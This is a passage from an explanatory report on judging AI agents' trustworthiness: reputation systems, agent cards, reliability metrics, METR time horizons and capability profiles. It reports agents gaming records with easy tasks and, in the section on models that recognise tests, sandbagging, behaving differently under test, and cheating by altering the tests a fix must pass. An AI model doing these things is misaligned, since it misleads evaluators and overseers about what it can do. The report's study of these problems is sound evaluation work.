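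A past record is also evidence of willingness. Each success shows that the vehicle was able to deliver and that it didn't abandon the job for a more rewarding one. A count of failures alone is less informative because it doesn't show whether the vehicle lacked ability or commitment.

Jøsang and Ismail add that keeping records can improve behaviour, because a seller has a reason to be honest now if it expects future customers to see its ratings. This may work less well when the seller is an LLM agent. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that marketplaces for such agents often receive only noisy, biased complaints, and that an LLM may respond more to the wording of its prompt than to a penalty that would deter a rational seller.

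### Newcomers, easy tasks and replaced models

An agent with no history has an expected success rate of (0 + 1)/(0 + 0 + 2) = 0.5. This score reflects a lack of evidence, but it is higher than that of an agent with 3 successes and 9 failures, which is 4/14, or about 0.29, so the second agent would gain by returning under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets where new identities are easy to create, and concludes that the threat of a bad reputation may not be enough to discipline agents there.

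SPORAS, an older system that Huynh and colleagues review, starts every new user at the lowest possible score and lets nobody fall below it. Users with bad records therefore gain nothing by starting again, but an honest newcomer gets the same score as the worst cheat. Newcomers can build a record only if somebody takes a chance on them. In the FIRE simulation, customers sometimes try an unknown provider, and do so less often as they learn more about the others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving little-trusted agents small jobs under close oversight, and more freedom as their record grows. *AgentReputation*, a 2026 framework for software engineering agents, still lists this "cold start" as an open problem.

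An agent can also build a high score by doing easy tasks. Suppose a coding agent has corrected 95 spelling mistakes and repaired none of 5 serious faults. Its overall score is 96/102, or about 0.94, but its score on serious faults alone is 1/7, or about 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may do this deliberately by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. If each spelling correction counts a tenth as much as a serious fault, the agent's score falls to 10.5/16.5, or about 0.64, which is still far too generous. A task's price is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing different kinds of obligation separately, which gives the right answer here but leaves less evidence for each kind.

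A good record can even help someone commit fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

A record can also become misleading because the agent has changed. Suppose a coding agent repaired 47 of 50 faults before its operator replaced the underlying model last week, and has repaired 4 of 10 since. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the counts, the combined record gives an estimated success rate of 52/62, or about 0.84, while the new model's results alone give 5/12, or about 0.42.

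Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of each result whenever a newer one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that succeeds 25 times and then fails 25 times has an expected success rate of about 0.14, compared with 0.5 without forgetting. However, at this factor the remembered results together never count as more than ten, so even an agent that always succeeds can't have an expected success rate above 11/12. When an agent's model is replaced, forgetting starts to help only after the new model has produced some results.

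Starting a new record whenever the model changes would be quicker, but the agent would then be a newcomer again. The trustor would also need to know about the change. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) include a reference to the underlying model in their formal description of an agent, but note that the model may be opaque.

*MiniRep* (2026) covers a narrower case, in which several LLM agents debate the same question and a program combines their answers. It rates each agent on its behaviour in the current task as well as its history, so it can catch a sudden change in behaviour. It also limits the influence of agents that share a model. The same precaution would make sense for witnesses, since ten agents with the same model may all make the same mistake, and adding up their reports would count that mistake ten times.

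### Three reputation designs

Tomašev and colleagues compare three ways of storing a reputation so that agents who have never met can use it.

| Design | What it stores | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable ledger | The outcome of every task, with the resources used and whether the agent met its deadlines and constraints | Nobody can alter or delete past entries | An agent can fill it with easy tasks |
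| Web of trust | Signed credentials for particular skills, from many issuers | A trustor can search for the skill it needs | A credential is only as good as the issuer's check |
| Behavioural metrics | Scores for clear reasoning and for following safety rules | It shows how the agent works as well as what it produces | An agent's explanation may not match how it reached its answer |

The web of trust best handles the case of the coding agent that is good only at correcting spelling, because a credential for that skill doesn't certify the agent to repair serious faults. The ledger is better at preserving a record of failures, since an agent can choose not to mention a credential it failed to earn. The two could be combined. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator who has verified a finished task should sign a receipt stating who did it, when and to what specification, and that this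 receipt should enter the agent's permanent record.

These receipts and skill credentials depend on digital signatures, which let anyone check who issued a statement and whether anybody has changed it since. Signatures don't show that the statement was true. Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. One party can create many identities to manipulate reputations, much as the eBay sellers rated each other, or a delegator can report false failures to drive a competitor out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues propose the receipts and credentials but don't report any tests of them.

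### Agent cards and registries

In 2026, an agent looking online for another agent's help is more likely to find a description than a credential. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, lets each agent publish an "agent card" at a predictable web address. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), version 1.0.0 of the standard defines 14 fields for the card. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a data analysis agent whose card lists statistical analysis as a skill, with sample requests such as running a t-test to compare two groups. A coordinating agent can collect cards from a registry and send a subtask to the agent whose description fits it best.

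The provider writes these descriptions and can also sign the card. *We Have All the Cards* explains that a signature shows only where the card came from and that it has not been altered, so the claims in an authentic card may still be false. Signing is optional, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the assurance it provides as a baseline that applies only to agents with signed cards.

Registries that match agents to tasks have the same limitation. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, states that a match from its discovery service can't prove that an agent has the declared capability or is authorised to use it. The design keeps the provider's original wording alongside standard tags, so a person can review what the provider claimed.

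Some registries include more than descriptions. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain with separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Another proposal, ERC-8126, gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Of the 13 standards that Xia and colleagues class as directly about AI agents, only two had reached final status, although developers already use many drafts. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries will scale, and prefer markets where agents bid for tasks and delegators check an agent's certificates before accepting its bid.

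### Identity, permission and ability

A trustor can easily mistake one kind of proof for another, because a signature may be involved in all of them.

| What the trustor wants to know | Suitable evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | A signature made with its registered key | Whether it is any good |
| What it is permitted to do | An access token for one folder, or a signed authorisation to spend up to a set amount | Whether it can do the task, or will misuse the access |
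| What it can do | Results on comparable tasks | Whether it can still do it now |

Huynh and colleagues explain why ordinary security checks don't show whether an agent can deliver its task. A login system protects its owner from visitors who shouldn't have access, but a delegator needs protection from a poor service provider, which may have perfectly valid proof of identity.

Permission to edit a faulty file doesn't show that a coding agent can repair it. An attacker can also trick an agent into misusing valid permissions, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend limiting access to what each task needs and, for high-stakes work, granting it only while the task lasts. An agent that delegates part of a job should pass on only the access that part requires. These limits reduce the damage any one agent can do.

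### How declared skills compare with behaviour

There is some evidence about whether agents behave as their cards claim. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that reads an agent's card and generates requests to test it. For an agent that declares only that it looks up current weather, the tool uses three kinds of request:

- one that fits the skill, such as asking for the weather in Paris;
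- one clearly outside it, such as scheduling a meeting;
- a near miss, such as asking how much snow Boston had last winter.

A language model rates each answer. Where possible, the tool also checks a log of the software tools that the agent used, because answers alone can be misleading. In one failure pattern that Red Hat describes, an agent receives a request outside its declared skill, uses a tool that its card doesn't mention, and then politely refuses. In another, the agent answers a question about today's weather in Tokyo with general facts about the climate, without looking anything up. Failures were most common on requests that sound like the agent's real job but fall outside it.

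These tests mostly measure whether an agent stays within its declaration, not how well it does the declared job. An agent that looks up the weather but misreads the temperature could still score well. Red Hat also warns that the model doing the rating may share the agent's weaknesses. So far, the tool tests only single exchanges.

Red Hat also cites a 2026 audit that found that 12% of the add-on "skills" in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent, were malicious. That is a good reason not to install a skill based only on its description, but it doesn't show how many of the rest work as advertised. Red Hat doesn't report how often agents fail its own tests either, so a trustor has no general figure for how likely a declared skill is to be real.

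## Tested capability and reliability

A trustor who can't wait for a track record can test an agent before giving it any work, and can choose the test conditions. For example, a dispatcher can test a vehicle on an icy night with a full load and 4 units of charge, without waiting for a customer to place such an order. Testers of coding agents mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of marking the results. A typical task gives the agent a faulty program to repair, and software then runs tests to check whether the repair works.

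Most benchmarks report an agent's average success rate over all their tasks, which measures capability, or how much the agent can do. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different reliability.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two coding agents each succeed in 90% of their runs. Agent A solves the same 90% of tasks every time and always fails the rest, while Agent B solves each task in 90% of its attempts. If each agent attempts each task only once, their scores will look similar.

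The difference between the agents appears when they repeat a task. On a task picked at random, agent A has a 0.90 probability of succeeding eight times in a row, because it always succeeds on the 90% of tasks it can do. Agent B has an independent 0.9 chance of succeeding on each attempt, so its probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

| Probability of | Agent A | Agent B |
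|---|---|---|
| Success in one run of a random task | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eight successes in eight runs of that task | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| At least one success in eight runs of that task | 0.90 | Almost 1 |
| Success on eight different random tasks, one run each | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Researchers write pass^k for the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. Agent A suits a job that repeats every night, and once people learn which tasks it can't do, they can give those to someone else. Agent B is better if someone can recognise a bad result and ask for another attempt, because at least one of two attempts succeeds 99% of the time. But this works only if a failed attempt does no lasting harm. The last row shows that the two agents are equally likely to complete every task in a batch of different tasks.

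Single runs are often misleading. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers repeated benchmark tasks five times. Of the 24 tasks that the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. On repeated runs, the agent tended to do worse on tasks it had previously passed and better on those it had previously failed. These changes cancelled out, so its average performance hardly changed.

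### Measuring consistency and robustness

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as several properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents and proposes twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, safety and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results).

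Their measure of outcome consistency is:

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1.00 because p is 1 or 0 for every task. Agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request three times out of five, for a score of (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

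With few runs, the formula overstates how consistent agents are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five have the same result.

Two further measures compare the steps an agent takes on different runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, and on the next run reads the file, runs the tests and then edits it. The mix is identical, so the first measure is 1. Two of the three positions differ, so the second is 1/3. Another measure covers how much the cost of a task varies between runs. If it typically varies by half its average, the score is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.61.

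For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues change something that shouldn't matter and compare success rates:

R = min(success rate after the change / original success rate, 1)

To test robustness, researchers inject faults, such as a tool that times out, and change the format of the agent's environment, for example by reordering the fields in a database's replies. They also rephrase the request. An agent that solves 80% of tasks with the original wording and 72% after rewording has a prompt robustness of 0.9 (72/80).

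Because R compares two averages, it can miss changes in which tasks an agent passes. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks that it used to pass and pass ten that it used to fail, R is still 1. R also doesn't show whether a drop comes from consistent or occasional failures. An agent that falls from 100% to 60% may now fail four tasks in ten every time, or it may still pass each task some of the time. To distinguish these cases, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports the average along with a floor, the share of tasks that the agent always passes, and a ceiling, the share that it passes at least once.

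Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% scores 0.99, which would look excellent in an average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 proposal that adopts many of these measures, avoids a combined score. Under this proposal, testers also set minimum results before the runs begin, so they can't choose a standard they already know the agent has met.

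### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

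Each agent attempted every task five times and faced five rewordings of each request, altered formats, and tools that failed with a probability of 20%. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random word choice that normally makes a model's output vary. Some variation remained because small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic can change what a model writes.

Over these two years of releases, success rates rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The parts of reliability also moved differently:

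- **Outcome consistency** stayed low for all the models. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run.
- **Choice of actions** was steadier than their order, and costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.
- **Robustness to faults and altered formats** was close to the maximum for most models, but rewording a request still hurt many of them. An agent could recover from a broken tool and then fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
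- **Violations of the airline's rules** became much rarer in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Another possible reason is that a small model can be consistent by failing every time, which scores as highly as succeeding every time. A trustor should therefore read outcome consistency together with the success rate, or use pass^k, which counts only successes.

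Reliability needs to be measured separately, even for a very capable model. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails would also be reliable, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. By the formula, an agent with an average success rate a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 99% success, consistency is at least 0.96, so high capability nearly guarantees it. At 90%, it can be anywhere from 0.64 (agent B) to 1 (agent A), and at 50% it can be anything from 0 to 1. Even a very high score doesn't measure robustness, since the agent may have been tested on only one wording of each task.

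The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and feeds their output back to it, and a different one might change the results. The study also removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

### Whether newer models have caught up

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) is a good test of whether reliability improves more slowly than average success, because it includes both GPT-5.2, which was in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, and OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra. Agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 58%, while the estimated chance of 20 successes in a row rose from 12% to 47%. On these tasks, reliability improved faster than average success, the reverse of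 what Rabanser and colleagues found.

Other models that can do most of the tasks are still erratic.

| Model | At least one success in 20 runs | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 12% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, at just under 48%. GPT-6 Astra came second by this measure but only fifth by average success, so a trustor who chose by average success would have passed over it.

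In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on software they haven't seen before, the two strongest models resemble agents A and B. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 27% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23%. Opus solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 on all five runs, while Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 on all five. Opus is the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, and Astra for someone who needs the first attempt to work. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual tasks, but its overall score was the most stable of any model because the variations on different tasks cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore not evidence that an agent performs consistently on individual tasks.

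Repeating a test can also show that an agent fails consistently. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, failed every task on all three attempts, so asking it to try again would have been pointless.

The lag Rabanser and colleagues found is real for the models and tasks they tested, but it isn't a general rule. Among the newest models, agents of similar ability differ so much in consistency that a trustor has to measure each agent's consistency individually.

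### Time horizons

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes results easier to interpret by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

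To estimate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The curve can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability of success is 1/2.

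A stricter success threshold shortens the horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two figures imply that b is about 0.81, which we can use to extend the curve.

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
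| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extended curve |

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The last two rows also depend on the curve having the right shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. If this is true of GPT-5, a customer who wants slightly more than 80% reliability might have to give it tasks of a minute or two instead of about half an hour.

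The 50% horizon doesn't show whether a model resembles agent A or agent B. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of eight successes in a row on a random task of that length is therefore not much more than a third.

Horizons have grown very quickly. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 when it came out early in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which is wide because the suite contained few very long tasks. By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant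 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast but becoming harder to measure. In an update that month, METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Forecasters can tolerate such errors because they affect most models in similar ways, but a trustor deciding whether to hand over a ten-hour job needs an accurate horizon at a success rate much higher than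 50%.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose a vehicle makes n trial deliveries and all of them succeed. If its true success rate is s, the chance of this happening is sⁿ. An agent with a success rate of only 90% will pass a five-run test without a failure 59% of the time, so five successes can't establish much. The usual approach is to find the lowest success rate that would still produce n straight successes at least 5% of the time:

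s = 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 1 − 3/n when n is large

| Successes with no failures | Success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |
| 2,995 | At least 99.9% |

To show a 99% success rate, a tester needs 299 runs if none fail and about 470 if one fails. When an agent solves a task in all six of METR's runs, its true success rate on that task could still be as low as 61%.

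Repeating the same few tasks shows little about how an agent will do on other tasks. A dispatcher who sees an agent succeed 300 times on one delivery route learns a lot about that route but very little about the rest of the city. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 made 10,140 runs, but they covered only 507 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its average accounts for this repetition and extends about three percentage points either side. If the runs had been independent, it would have extended about one point either side. Roughly 950 independent runs would have given an interval as wide as the actual one. A tester who wants to know how an agent will do on new tasks should usually use the testing budget for more tasks, with enough repetition to see whether the agent is consistent.

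### Tasks the model has already seen

A statistical bound assumes that the test resembles the work, which can be false in several ways. The model's training data may have included the test tasks or their answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose an agent has memorised the answers to 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and can solve half of the other 40. It will score 80% but solve only 50% of new tasks. More runs won't reveal this, because the agent will give the memorised answers every time. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test.

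One remedy is to keep the tasks private. METR does this with some of its tasks and runs open models on them only through providers that retain none of the data. But outsiders can't check a private task for mistakes, and mistakes are common enough to matter. Researchers could find the 24 faulty tasks in τ-bench because the benchmark is public. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one and found that nearly every agent looked better on the corrected set, since a wrong answer key marks correct work as a failure.

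Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating fresh variants of each task, with different names, values and formats. An agent that has memorised one answer will get the others wrong. The variants also test robustness, although an agent could still pass them all with a method that works only on that type of task.

### Tests and real work

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's are self-contained and well specified, and software can mark them. In a real project, a programmer may have to work out what a colleague wanted, and a fix that passes the tests may still be too messy to keep. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. METR also timed people who were new to the task, so a "two-hour task" is one a new contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well might need much less time.

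The November tests included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Testers can respond by trying agents on real work, as OpenAI did with its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. The 46% is close to METR's 50% threshold, which suggests a horizon of perhaps two to four hours for this work, well below the roughly 12 hours that METR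 estimated on its own tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at 80% success. Naam estimates that the horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the projection, which uses a general index of AI capability instead of METR's direct measurements. Real workloads may also include tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower an agent's success rate without showing a weakness in the agent. Even so, a trustor shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do in an office.

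*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is probably the most useful kind of test for an employer, because it uses the employer's own tasks and standards. However, it is slow, and the results may not apply to other employers.

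Trying out an agent on real work can do real damage, so it matters how much freedom the agent has. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person approves everything it does, but unacceptable if it works alone. An employer can therefore start the agent on supervised work and count the supervisor's corrections.

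Test results of every kind go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence from the exact system in use. If the operator changes the model, the prompt or the tools, testers have to repeat the parts of the test that the change could affect. Retesting is usually quicker than waiting for a new track record to build up. METR, for example, typically needs a week or two for an evaluation of about a thousand runs.

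### Models that recognise tests

A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a vehicle's battery drains the same way in a test as in use. If the model is more careful during tests than at work, its results will overstate its reliability. It could also perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. That would mislead anyone trying to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and it would lead a trustor to pass over a capable agent.

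Cheating inflates results more directly. An agent may satisfy the marking software without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that its code fix is supposed to pass. METR looks for such cases with automatic searches and human reviewers, and corrects the scores.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR also investigated whether the model was underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI system reviewed the reasoning GPT-5 had written during the tests, and that OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review found many cases of cheating. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its actions, and METR expects the check to need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

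Testers can also make tests harder to tell apart from ordinary work and compare an agent's test results with its results on the job. If an agent passes 95% of its tests but 70% of similar tasks at work, the trustor should plan on 70%, whatever the reason for the difference.

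## Fit between an agent's capabilities and a task's demands

A vehicle may have passed every test with ordinary groceries but never carried a wedding cake up a gravel track, so it has no success rate for that job. But a dispatcher can work out what the job demands, such as carrying a fragile load and finding an unmarked turning, and compare those demands with the capabilities the vehicle has shown on other jobs. This check requires profiles of the agent and the task, scored on the same scales.

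### Capabilities as ranges

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, use a model that Azevedo-Sa and others had introduced in 2021. In this model, trust is the probability that a trustee's capabilities meet a task's requirements. Each capability has a score from 0 to 1, and so does each requirement. The trustor doesn't know a capability exactly, so it keeps a range from a lower limit ℓ to an upper limit u, and treats every value in the range as equally likely. If a task requires level r, the probability that the trustee reaches it is:

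- 1, if r is at or below ℓ
- (u − r) / (u − ℓ), if r is between ℓ and u
- 0, if r is at or above u

Multiplying these probabilities for all the capabilities gives the trust for the whole task.

In an invented example, a dispatch program estimates a vehicle's carrying ability at between 0.4 and 0.8 and its navigation at between 0.5 and 1.0. A delivery requires 0.5 for carrying and 0.6 for navigation. The probabilities that the vehicle meets these requirements are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.80, so trust is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

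In the 2021 model, if the requirements fall inside the ranges, a success raises the lower limits to those requirements and a failure lowers the upper limits to them. The last column shows how this changes trust in the vehicle for a harder job it has never tried, which requires 0.6 for carrying and 0.7 for navigation.

| | Carrying | Navigation | Trust for the harder job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.30 |
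| After a success | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.50 |
| After a failure | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 |

If the vehicle gets lost with a load it could easily carry, the rule still lowers its carrying score, and one unlucky trip is enough to bring trust to zero. Ali and colleagues' version allows for luck by looking for ranges that would predict the share of successes on the task so far. After three successes in four runs, for example, the target trust is 0.75. That share doesn't show which capability was at fault, because a probability of 0.75 for carrying and 1 for navigation fits it as well as about 0.87 for each. Identifying the weaker capability requires results from jobs with a different mix of demands, such as a light load on a confusing route.

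A new agent starts with a range of 0 to 1 for every capability, so trust in it for the first delivery would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This number depends heavily on how many capabilities the engineer lists. If a task requires 0.5 on each of ten capabilities, trust in a new agent is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The multiplication also assumes that the capabilities are independent. Ali and colleagues suggest merging closely related ones, such as sensing and identification.

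### Choosing who gets the task

Ali and colleagues use trust to decide whether a person or a robot should do a task. Their program weighs trust against the reward for success and the cost of using each agent, which in its simplest form gives:

expected total reward = trust × reward − cost

Suppose the program's trust is 0.6 for the vehicle, which costs 3 to use, and 0.9 for a human courier, who costs 10. For a delivery worth 20, the vehicle's expected reward is 12 − 3 = 9 and the courier's is 18 − 10 = 8, so the vehicle gets the job. For a delivery worth 40, the expected rewards are 21 and 26, so the courier gets it. The less trusted agent can therefore be the right choice when the task is worth little.

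In simulations of one human and one robot with two capabilities, this method earned the team more than random allocation did. It also beat an earlier method that picks the capable, available agent who would finish soonest. The advantage held both when the program started with no knowledge of the human's capabilities and after it had learned them. However, the method was tested only in simulations where each task's requirements were already scored. A real dispatcher would have to estimate those requirements, such as how much navigation a gravel track takes.

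Newcomers have the same difficulty here as in reputation systems. A new vehicle with a trust of 0.20 and a cost of 3 has an expected reward of 1 for the delivery worth 20, so it loses to the courier and never gets the chance to show that it could have done the job.

### Demand scales for language models

Carrying and navigation are fairly obvious things to score for a vehicle. Choosing what to score for a language model is much harder, because the same model might have to translate a contract and check a proof. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. A separate number records how hard the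 answer is to guess. A puzzle about what someone with a false belief will do might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used written criteria to score 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its scores agreed closely with a consensus of five people. The resulting collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

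They then ran 15 language models on these questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of very hard questions would lower the model's average score but hardly change this figure.

Comparing the two profiles can explain a failure as well as predict it. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is 2 and the task needs 4. A trustor who knows this can look for a model that is stronger in that ability, or take that part of the work away from the model.

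For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor of its results on individual questions, using only the 19 numbers for each question. They compared these predictors with a small language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a predictor that used a numerical summary of the question's words. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a question the language model got right above one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5.

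| Questions to predict | Demand scores | Trained language model | Summary of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand scores are most useful where a trustor most needs them, on unfamiliar work. (A summary by Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reports "~88% accuracy" for two of the models in Microsoft's *ADeLe*. The matching figures in the paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which are not the share of predictions that came true.)

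Some of this success has little to do with ability. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predictor using only a question's unusualness, length and guessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, but only 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Predictions also became less accurate for the models most like today's. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that ADeLe's first version predates much stronger models and agents, and has asked other researchers to help develop new versions.

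### Too much or too little of a tendency

An agent can have every ability a task needs and still fail because of how it tends to behave. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the approach to these tendencies, which they call propensities. More of a capability never hurts, but a propensity such as caution can be too strong or too weak. Each task therefore has an ideal band, from b₁ to b₂, and the probability of success is proportional to:

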